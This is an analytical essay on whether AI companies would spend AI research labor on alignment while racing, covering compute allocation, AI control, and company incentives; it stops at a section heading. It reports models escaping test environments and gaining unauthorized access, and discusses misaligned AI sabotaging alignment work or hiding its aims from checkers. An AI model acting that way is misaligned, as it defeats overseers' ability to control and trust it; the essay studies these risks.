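# Would AI Developers Spend Their AI Research Labor on Alignment While Racing?

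## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and the question of how much it would get

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it resembles other machine-learning research. A researcher trains a model, tests whether it deceives people or cheats on its tasks, looks for the cause, changes the training and tests again. Alignment research is one kind of safety work, which also includes monitoring, security and safeguards against misuse. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety.

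The companies that build the most capable AI systems plan to have those systems do much of the alignment research. In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and has run grant programs for technical safety research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include this in their published safety plans. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, and according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

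One argument for the plan is that it could help safety research keep pace with capabilities research. If AI systems make capabilities research go ten times as fast, a safety team working at human pace will face ten years' worth of new systems in a single year, and hiring cannot close that gap. More AI workers might, because their number can grow far faster than a human profession can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimated this growth at about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025, because the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Cotra imagines early systems helping people control and align the next generation, which then helps with the one after.

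An obvious objection is that the plan relies on AI systems before anyone knows whether they can be trusted. Cotra accepts that misalignment in the early systems would be a huge obstacle. An AI system that wanted to escape human control would have reason to do alignment research badly in ways that are hard to spot. Her answer is "control", in which people monitor and restrict AI workers on the assumption that some may be working against them. If people check everything, the work goes only as fast as they can check it, and if they stop checking, the AI systems gain the freedom that control is meant to prevent. She is still fairly hopeful that developers can use control to get useful work from systems that are not yet far beyond human ability.

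### The window

The plan needs a window when AI systems can do useful alignment research but are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Cotra focuses on a part of this window she calls "crunch time", when AI has automated most of the research at a leading company and progress has sped up sharply as a result. The speedup comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Progress that people had expected to take ten or twenty years could then take a year or two, or six months.

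Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, summarizes her view as "perhaps a year or less" of crunch time between the automation of AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI. She treats twelve months as the default and mentions two years and six years as possibilities. These are one forecaster's judgments, and there are no measurements to check them against. Cotra thinks the plan needs a window of at least six months to a year, without any heroic slowdown, and enough warning to notice it approaching. If AI systems went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful in days or weeks, developers would have no time to redirect AI labor to alignment.

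The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which they become very good at making their successors learn more efficiently but remain poor at everything else, so months of crunch time pass without any AI labor suited to safety work. She thinks alignment research is less at risk of this than most fields, because so much of it resembles the machine-learning work that AI systems already do well. She expects AI systems to lag further behind in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, where success is harder to recognize quickly and so harder to train for.

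Cotra considers a one-year window unacceptable. Given a clear warning, she would stretch the transition to ten years or more, increasing AI capabilities in small steps. But she sees slowing down and redirecting labor as parts of one policy. A developer or government can choose how much AI labor goes into making better AI, from nearly all of it on the default path to none in a complete pause.

### One fleet of chips, three uses

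AI labor is research work that AI systems do. Its quantity depends on compute, the chips and chip time that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. A company can increase the AI labor it spends on alignment by taking chips away from something else, whereas to get more human alignment researchers it has to find and train them.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and three uses for them. The figures are invented.

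| Use of chips | Starting split | Safety takes from capabilities | Safety takes from customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Answering customer requests | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety work | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Either shift triples the chips for safety work. Taking them from capabilities research cuts that research by a third, while taking them from customers cuts the developer's capacity to serve the people who pay for the chips by two-thirds. Engineers could make either change, but the value of the chips' other uses is an obstacle.

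OpenAI has published figures on how its allocation of compute changed after it restricted the use of one model. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training work that OpenAI tracked, while the allocation to other models rose by enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. Nothing in the figures indicates that the chips went to safety work. This is a reason for caution about any limit on capabilities research, because such a limit frees compute without determining how it is used.

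*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies disclose how they divide their chips, illustrates the same point. In its example, pacing (deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up) reduces the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. Serving customers then takes 51 percent, which leaves at most 29 percent for everything else, including safety.

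A research program also needs chips both to run its AI workers and to run the experiments those workers design. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes both people and AI systems and compute means the chips available for research. Under this formula, ten times as much labor with the same compute speeds up progress only about 3.5 times, while ten times as much of both speeds it up ten times. The formula describes progress in capabilities, and applying it to alignment research is an assumption, but a safety team with ten thousand AI assistants and few chips for experiments could probably do much less research than the number of assistants suggests.

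The formula also gives a rough estimate of how quickly a shift would erase a developer's lead in a race. Suppose the front developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and makes the first shift in the table, which cuts both labor and compute for capabilities research by a third. Its software progress falls to two-thirds of the old rate. A rival that continues at full speed gains one month in every three and catches up after nine months. Cotra expects the top few companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins, in which case the rival would catch up within about three months. This estimate leaves out growth in training compute and assumes that the rival does not slow down too.

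### How much of AI research AI was doing by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can take on a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay. But agent time is a poor guide to how much research gets done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, and over half of the successful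 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).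 Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of capability progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. (She now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. AI has sped up only the methods, so for capability to advance twice as fast, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, so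 labor must have grown four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold, a number she calls very uncertain. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but research compute is a different quantity. Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so it weakens the 80 percent figure without replacing it with a measured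 one. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. She interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

AI research was not yet fully automated by December 2026, but AI systems already seem able to do at least some alignment research. A system that can finish a well-defined machine learning experiment can finish one about deception or oversight, and Cotra remarked in 2025 that her friends who got large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. Developers already decide every week how much AI labor to spend on safety.

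### Three questions and four views

Discussions of the plan tend to merge three questions that can have different answers: whether developers would shift AI labor to safety work, whether that labor would be enough, and whether anyone outside the company could tell.

Whether developers would shift AI labor to alignment depends on their incentives and decisions. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because they do not shift enough, rather than because alignment proves too hard. The companies have not said what share of their AI labor they would redirect, and they would be under tremendous pressure from competitors when they had to choose. She guesses that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human workers might put the equivalent of 100 on safety, or 0.1 percent.

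A hundredth of a developer's AI labor might be enough, or even half might be too little, depending on how hard alignment is and how well AI systems do alignment research.

Whether outsiders could tell how much alignment gets depends partly on their access and partly on which experiments are counted as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and that independent evaluators monitor the numbers. METR had planned to examine Anthropic's split between capabilities and safety during its stay there, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

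Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is sixty times the share in Cotra's guess, though she was guessing about labor rather than compute, and about a more frantic period. The estimate is also the company's own, covers a single week, and doesn't show whether 6 percent would be enough.

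People who have thought about the plan hold roughly four views. Some expect most AI labor to stay on capabilities research, because a developer that diverts it risks losing its lead. Others expect companies to move AI labor to safety voluntarily as their systems become more dangerous, since a disaster would hurt them too. A third group doubts that the share matters much, because a small fraction of an enormous supply of AI labor could still do more alignment research than people have done so far. A fourth group thinks developers would make a large shift only under shared rules that required their rivals to do the same.

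## The case that most AI labor would stay on capabilities

Michael Dickens, who writes essays on AI risk, asks in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* whether companies would carry out the plan at all. He argues that most of their human researchers work on capabilities, and that companies will probably use AI systems of the same ability the same way. Companies also say they have to advance capabilities now to stay competitive. When the first company develops human-level AI, the second will be a few months behind at most, so the leader will have the same reason to continue. Dickens expects the leader to keep giving that reason until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

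The argument holds only if companies now put most of their researchers on capabilities and are likely to use AI labor much as they use human labor. It also requires that a rival be close behind, and that this remain a good enough reason to continue even as the systems become dangerous. Only the claim about today's researchers is close to settled.

### What companies do with people now

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety at the leading companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that about 100 times as much is invested in capabilities research as in alignment. If those were the only two uses of the money, alignment would get about 1 percent.

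Anthropic estimates that 6 percent of research compute goes to safety work, which implies a ratio closer to 16 to 1. Capabilities research gets far more on either figure, and both figures can be right, since Anthropic counted compute at one company and included safety work other than alignment.

Published research is a worse guide. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model sort them by title. The share of publications about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. One reader pointed out that Finke had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another pointed out that companies publish little of the work that improves their best models. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capabilities research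 secret will look more focused on safety than it is.

### Whether AI labor would follow the same split

Dickens infers companies' priorities from how they allocate their staff, but that allocation also depends on whom they can hire, a limit that doesn't apply to AI labor. According to one reply to Dickens's essay, safety research is currently shorter of labor than capabilities research. If a shortage of people explains part of today's split between the two, cheap AI labor could raise safety's share even if companies' priorities stayed the same.

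Other differences between AI and human labor also favor using AI for capabilities work. A person thinking about alignment at a whiteboard costs only a salary, while an AI system doing the same work takes up chips that have other valuable uses.

AI labor is also easier to use where people can check the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group published the scenario *AI 2027*, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that it is relatively easy to tell which AI research is working, because the resulting systems perform better. He sees no equally fast and reliable signal for alignment, since a very capable misaligned system might realize this and hide it. Dickens has a similar worry about AI systems that are smarter than the people checking them. A company that valued both kinds of research equally could still assign most of its AI workers to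 capabilities, because it could tell whether they were doing the job there.

Today's split is a reasonable first guess for AI labor, then, but it could be wrong in either direction.

### How much a close rival rules out

A rival would probably be close behind the leader. Cotra guesses the gap would be about a month, which is shorter than Dickens's few months. The leader may not know how far ahead it is, because companies keep their strongest systems private for a time.

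Whether a close rival prevents the leader from moving labor to safety depends on how much labor the leader wants to move. In the rough estimate in the previous section, a developer that moved a third of its capabilities compute to safety used up a three-month lead in nine months. If it moved a tenth instead, its software progress would fall to nine-tenths of the old rate, the rival would gain one month in every ten, and the lead would last thirty months. Even a one-month lead would last ten months, most of a one-year crunch time. In the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, this smaller shift would move 6,000 chips and raise the safety share of compute from 10 to 16 percent.

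These leads would run out sooner if progress compounded, because a developer that fell slightly behind would also have weaker AI researchers for the next step. Still, competition seems only to discourage a small shift toward safety, but to make a very large one hard to sustain. Dickens's argument supports the claim that most AI labor would stay on capabilities better than the claim that the safety share could not rise.

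A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has another reason to stay ahead. It can tell itself that stronger systems would let it do more to reduce the danger from everyone else's. That may be true of one company, but the leaders of several can believe it at the same time, and then they all keep racing.

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he suggests that if the leading company is irresponsible, a more responsible company that is behind could instead concentrate on safety research that the leader can import. One reader replied that it was very hard to imagine a company yielding to a leader it thought irresponsible, and perhaps even to one it thought responsible.

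### Whether danger would change the calculation

Dickens himself raises the main reply to his argument. Companies would probably say that it makes sense to push ahead with capabilities now because present systems are far from dangerous, but that this will be too risky once systems reach human level and are nearly dangerous. On this view, how companies split their research labor today is a poor guide to what they will do later.

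Dickens answers that a company that meant this would already be putting safety ahead of capabilities. He grants that a perfectly altruistic company might advance capabilities first and switch to safety at the critical time, a position he has some sympathy for but doesn't share. He sees little reason to believe any real company will do this.

His demand is fair, but today's spending is weak evidence of whether a company will switch later, because a company that sincerely plans to switch can have the same budget as one that never will until the day it does so. The companies' records are more informative. In his 2026 essay, Dickens writes that the leading companies often do poorly on safety evaluations, lobby against substantive regulation and retract non-binding commitments during periods of rapid development. The retractions matter most, because anyone who expects a switch is relying on a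 company to make a sacrifice later, when the pressure to continue will be greater than it is now.

A little evidence from 2026 supports this case. Anthropic's 6 percent figure dates from a time when AI was already speeding up its research, and a company that had switched to alignment would have a higher share. But there is no earlier figure on the same measure, so the share may have been rising, and Anthropic may not have thought its systems were at the point where it should switch.

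That point could be hard to recognize. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours later that month, asked why developers couldn't keep fixing such failures as they appeared. He replied that some failures may become obvious only when it is too late. A company that waits for clear evidence of danger before moving its AI labor to alignment might therefore get that evidence too late or not at all.

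### Pressures inside a company

Even executives who take the danger seriously have to divide chips among teams that can show very different returns. A chip used to serve customers earns money the same day. One used for capabilities research may help produce a better model to sell. Alignment research can also improve a product, but much of its value lies in disasters that don't happen, and some of its most useful results are reasons to delay a release.

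Customer demand has been growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted open roles in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research of all kinds made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, which can differ a lot from who already works there. But if the new salespeople succeed, serving their customers will require chips too. Outside shareholders, the audience for Anthropic's stock filing in November 2026, can follow revenue every quarter but have no comparable number for alignment.

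Safety staff usually have to ask for compute that other people control. Shlegeris imagines an AI company that talks about risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, though ten of its employees do. Those ten can build what they like as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. In some versions, they have 3 percent of the company's compute.

Readers disputed the 3 percent figure. One, who had argued for it, reasoned that ten people among about a thousand researchers would get 1 percent by a naive estimate, and could get somewhat more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI inside the company, would be obviously sensible. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, also started from 1 percent but lowered his estimate to perhaps 0.3 percent. He reasoned that a safety team isn't one of the groups that use the most compute,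 and that the company presumably considers its work less useful than what the other researchers are doing, or they would be doing it too. Another reader thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its Superalignment team and then withheld.

On a fleet of 100,000 chips, these guesses come to 3,000, 1,000 and 300 chips. They are guesses about an imaginary company, but all are well below Anthropic's 6 percent. Shlegeris treats Anthropic as a different case because he thinks many people there would try to use reasonable safety techniques. Shah thinks a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 percent.

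The ten would need more than compute. Shlegeris expects the company to undo any safety measure that makes someone else's work harder, so the ten would need measures that are inexpensive and take almost no effort from anyone else. Shah objects that almost nothing useful meets that condition, since even finding out what another team is running means interrupting busy people. He makes a partial exception for monitoring that reviews the AI systems' work afterward without delaying it. Another reader suggests measures that also improve the product, such as by catching attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

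AI labor could also make the ten easier to ignore. If a small trusted group can run the most important project with AI workers, the company may not tell its safety staff what the project involves. This would weaken one of the few sources of internal pressure, since employees can't object to work they don't know about.

Finally, a company can put off safety work one release at a time. Suppose it produces a stronger model every two months and believes it needs six months of safety work before its models reach some dangerous level, but doesn't know exactly where that level is. Before each release, the company would almost certainly lose its place at the front if it delayed for six months, while one more release would add only a small chance of disaster. Waiting until after the next model therefore looks sensible every time. After six releases, a year has passed and the company still hasn't done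 the work, although nobody decided against it.

### How much will there would be

How much AI labor goes to safety depends on how much a company or government is willing to give up for it. In Shlegeris's account, the most cautious developers make "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He usually takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that the developer's AI systems escape in the first year of use, and less than 5 percent if a system tries hard to defeat the safeguards. He thinks it pretty likely that developers won't hold themselves to this standard.

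To make a convincing safety case for a very capable system, a developer would have to show that the system wasn't hiding its aims, or that it could do little harm if it was. The developer would also have to protect the system from theft by the most capable states. If that took years, a company that waited would fall behind. Shlegeris expects even relatively reasonable developers to be in a great rush, and thinks some will be careless and unwilling to make much effort.

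Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, set out Plans A to D in 2025, which sort futures by how much time and labor people would be willing to spend on safety. *AI 2040*, a scenario he published with Kokotajlo's group in 2026, has separate lettered plans for a US president who takes office in 2029. Kokotajlo described those plans to 80,000 Hours.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Time gained for safety |
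| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Companies race as fast as they can | None |
| C | The US slows down a little, but not enough for China to overtake it | A few months at most |
| B | The US does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI projects | Depends on how well the sabotage works |
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance | About ten years |
| S | Governments shut development down | As long as the shutdown holds |

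The scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt recommends pushing for it but says it "isn't likely to happen". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the world is mostly still on the path of Plan D. These forecasters worry a great deal about AI, but they are also the people who would most like to see the larger shift, and they don't expect it.

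Even Plan C could supply far more safety labor than the ten employees would get. In the invented fleet, ten people with 3,000 chips use 36,000 chip-months in a year. A leader that paused capabilities research for three months and moved all 60,000 of its capabilities chips to safety would supply 180,000 chip-months, five times as much. Kokotajlo doubts that three months would be enough, however many chips were used. He expects that developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He finds it plausible that the work would take a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, a few years.

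## The case that companies would shift AI labor to safety as danger grows

People who expect AI companies to shift to safety voluntarily argue that if a company lost control of a very powerful system, its own staff and owners would be among the victims. They add that evidence of danger will become harder to dismiss as systems grow more capable, that customers won't buy agents that misbehave, and that worried employees can leave or protest. Once AI systems can do alignment research, companies will also be able to do more of it without relying on a small supply of human specialists. On this view, companies spend little on safety now because current systems aren't very dangerous, and they will spend more when that changes.

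### A developer's stake in its own safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that fear restrains companies this much. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he points out that the people who run AI companies often admit a substantial risk that superintelligent machines will wipe out humanity. They build them anyway, arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

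A company that wants to survive can have reason both to keep racing and to spend more on safety. Suppose a leading company is certain to reach superintelligence first at full speed. It thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent if it wins this way and 20 percent if its rival wins. Stopping would let the rival win and double the risk, including the risk to the company itself. But if moving AI labor to alignment would cut the risk to 5 percent should the company still win, it should do so as long as the delay gives the rival less than a one-in-three chance of winning. If the company puts the risk from a rival's win at 50 percent instead, that limit falls to one in nine.

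Although these numbers are invented, they illustrate why a company that trusts its rivals less will accept less delay for safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because it pushes ahead on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic gradually went from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to aiming to stay near the front without speeding it up, to seeing progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

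### Warnings that are harder to dismiss

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). This is roughly what the voluntary view predicts, on a small scale, since the companies disclosed the failures, accepted some delay and spent something on prevention.

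But a company can often explain an incident in more than one way, and some explanations require bigger changes than others. Engineers can fix a badly configured test, but if the model has bad goals, the company may have to change how it trains all its models. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, Anthropic wrote to Congress that misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with a reply in which Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the letter better.

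Evidence of danger may therefore have to accumulate until the easy explanations are no longer plausible. Such evidence also did not stop companies from backing away from earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) appeared in July, the month of the OpenAI break-in.

### What customers pay for

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts needs the agent to follow instructions. A Fortune profile of Amodei, under the heading "Safety leads to sales", connected this need to Anthropic's research on making models follow human intentions and finding out why they produce a given output. If customers pay for the results of this research, a company can do some alignment work without giving up revenue.

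But customers can reward only the behavior they see. A company will lose a client if its agent deletes the client's database, but a buyer can't tell whether an agent behaves well because it is aligned or because it isn't yet powerful enough to do otherwise. Some methods may improve both visible behavior and alignment, such as techniques for catching a coding agent that cheats on its tests. Others, such as research on whether a much stronger system would hide its aims, have no obvious buyer. A company may also use its strongest models for its own AI research before it sells them, when there are no customers to complain.

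Sometimes customers want a safeguard removed. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the company kept no copy of what they sent to its models or got back. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping this material for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, and its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* called the change "part of our safety work". In September, after working with more than 100 customers, the company changed the policy. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that would look for misuse while the data stayed in cloud storage the customer controlled. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again have zero retention on two of the models.

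Zarkesh counts this reversal among the safety policies that gave way to competition. Anthropic presents the new system as a way to have both privacy and monitoring. In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers. If the system works as described, Anthropic gave up a few months of monitoring and kept most of the safeguard. The safeguard is against misuse, so the episode is only indirect evidence about alignment. Still, the customers were pushing for less of something the company had said it needed for safety.

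### Staff who can leave or protest

AI companies compete hard for researchers, many of whom worry about what they are building. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

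In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Within days, the chief executives of several AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recounted in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. It is hard to tell how much Coxon influenced them.

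So employees can embarrass a company and draw attention to the danger. There is less evidence that they can change how it divides its compute. The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, because every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask companies to divide their compute differently. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. If people that senior think competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, more worry among the staff may not be enough.

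A resignation also removes a worried person from the company. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and Zarkesh writes that few people leave. Staff would probably have less power during the window than now, because a company whose AI systems do most of the research loses less when a researcher quits.

### An end to the shortage of safety researchers

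The same change makes it easier for a willing company to shift labor to safety, because it can reassign AI workers the same day instead of retraining people who may not want to move.

Zarkesh, who is otherwise critical, credits Anthropic with moving "a substantial number" of capabilities researchers to safety and with delaying its next large training run. A company that will reassign people, despite the trouble involved, might well reassign AI labor too. But Zarkesh gives no figures, and a company can move staff to safety while leaving most of its chips on capabilities work, since AI labor ends the shortage of people but doesn't make chips cheaper.

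The strategy that the pseudonymous writer CA23 attributes to Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) would be a very large voluntary shift. CA23 infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, partly because the lead will probably be less than a month. In the invented fleet of 100,000 chips, moving all 60,000 capabilities chips to safety for one month would provide 60,000 chip-months, as much as six months of safety work at the starting rate. That would be a real gain, but not enough for a company that needed years of alignment research.

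### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for voluntary action relies more on competition than on fear of disaster. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company adopts a safety practice, talented people prefer to work there because of it, and rivals adopt the practice to avoid losing them. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Companies can also adopt each other's published safety techniques, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders judge the whole industry. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

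His main example comes from recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gave another example in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and he said the other companies followed within a few months.

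There is some independent support for this. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and greater work with outside testers, and moved Meta up from sixth place overall to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies can evidently also copy each other in loosening rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but all gradually reversed course, which the institute's reviewers regarded as harmful.

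The race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can adopt without falling far behind. A published policy meets both conditions, but the safety share of AI labor meets neither very well, since companies rarely disclose it and a large increase would slow their capabilities research. A candidate can't tell OpenAI that she chose Anthropic for its safety share unless she knows both companies' shares. If companies published comparable figures, the race to the top might start to affect the safety share, though a rival would still have to decide that attracting recruits was worth moving chips from capabilities research to safety.

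Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. In his reply to Calvin, he lists examples from the past year, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to the Mythos model, support for state AI laws and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but suspects that circumstances forced several of them. His summary of Amodei's list includes no transfer of research compute to alignment.

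### Whether the top is high enough

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in that a company leading the field is more able to raise its rivals' standards, but also speeds the field up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore pushes others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to the "top". He considers that a bad trade because he thinks the top is "woefully inadequate". If alignment needed half of all AI labor and the best company devoted 10 percent to it, every rival could match that company and the industry would still fall far short.

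Mowshowitz likes the recruiting example but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice to get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits value it. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A company that can influence others from second place has less reason to insist on being first. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", another item that Amodei agrees the company could have handled better.

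The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, judged Anthropic more harshly on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

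More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included safety researchers who want AI development to stop and accelerationists who want it to go as fast as possible, so their agreement about Anthropic is little evidence of what they think it should do instead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

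Amodei openly says that leading the field accelerates it, which concedes much of the central charge. He and his critics disagree about whether Anthropic's influence on other companies makes up for that. Neither he nor the statement offers a measurement that would settle the matter. The statement could still weaken the race to the top by damaging the reputation that attracts recruits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Investors seem to have been less concerned. The share offering raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), although a day's notice gave buyers little time to reconsider.

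### What conduct this view predicts

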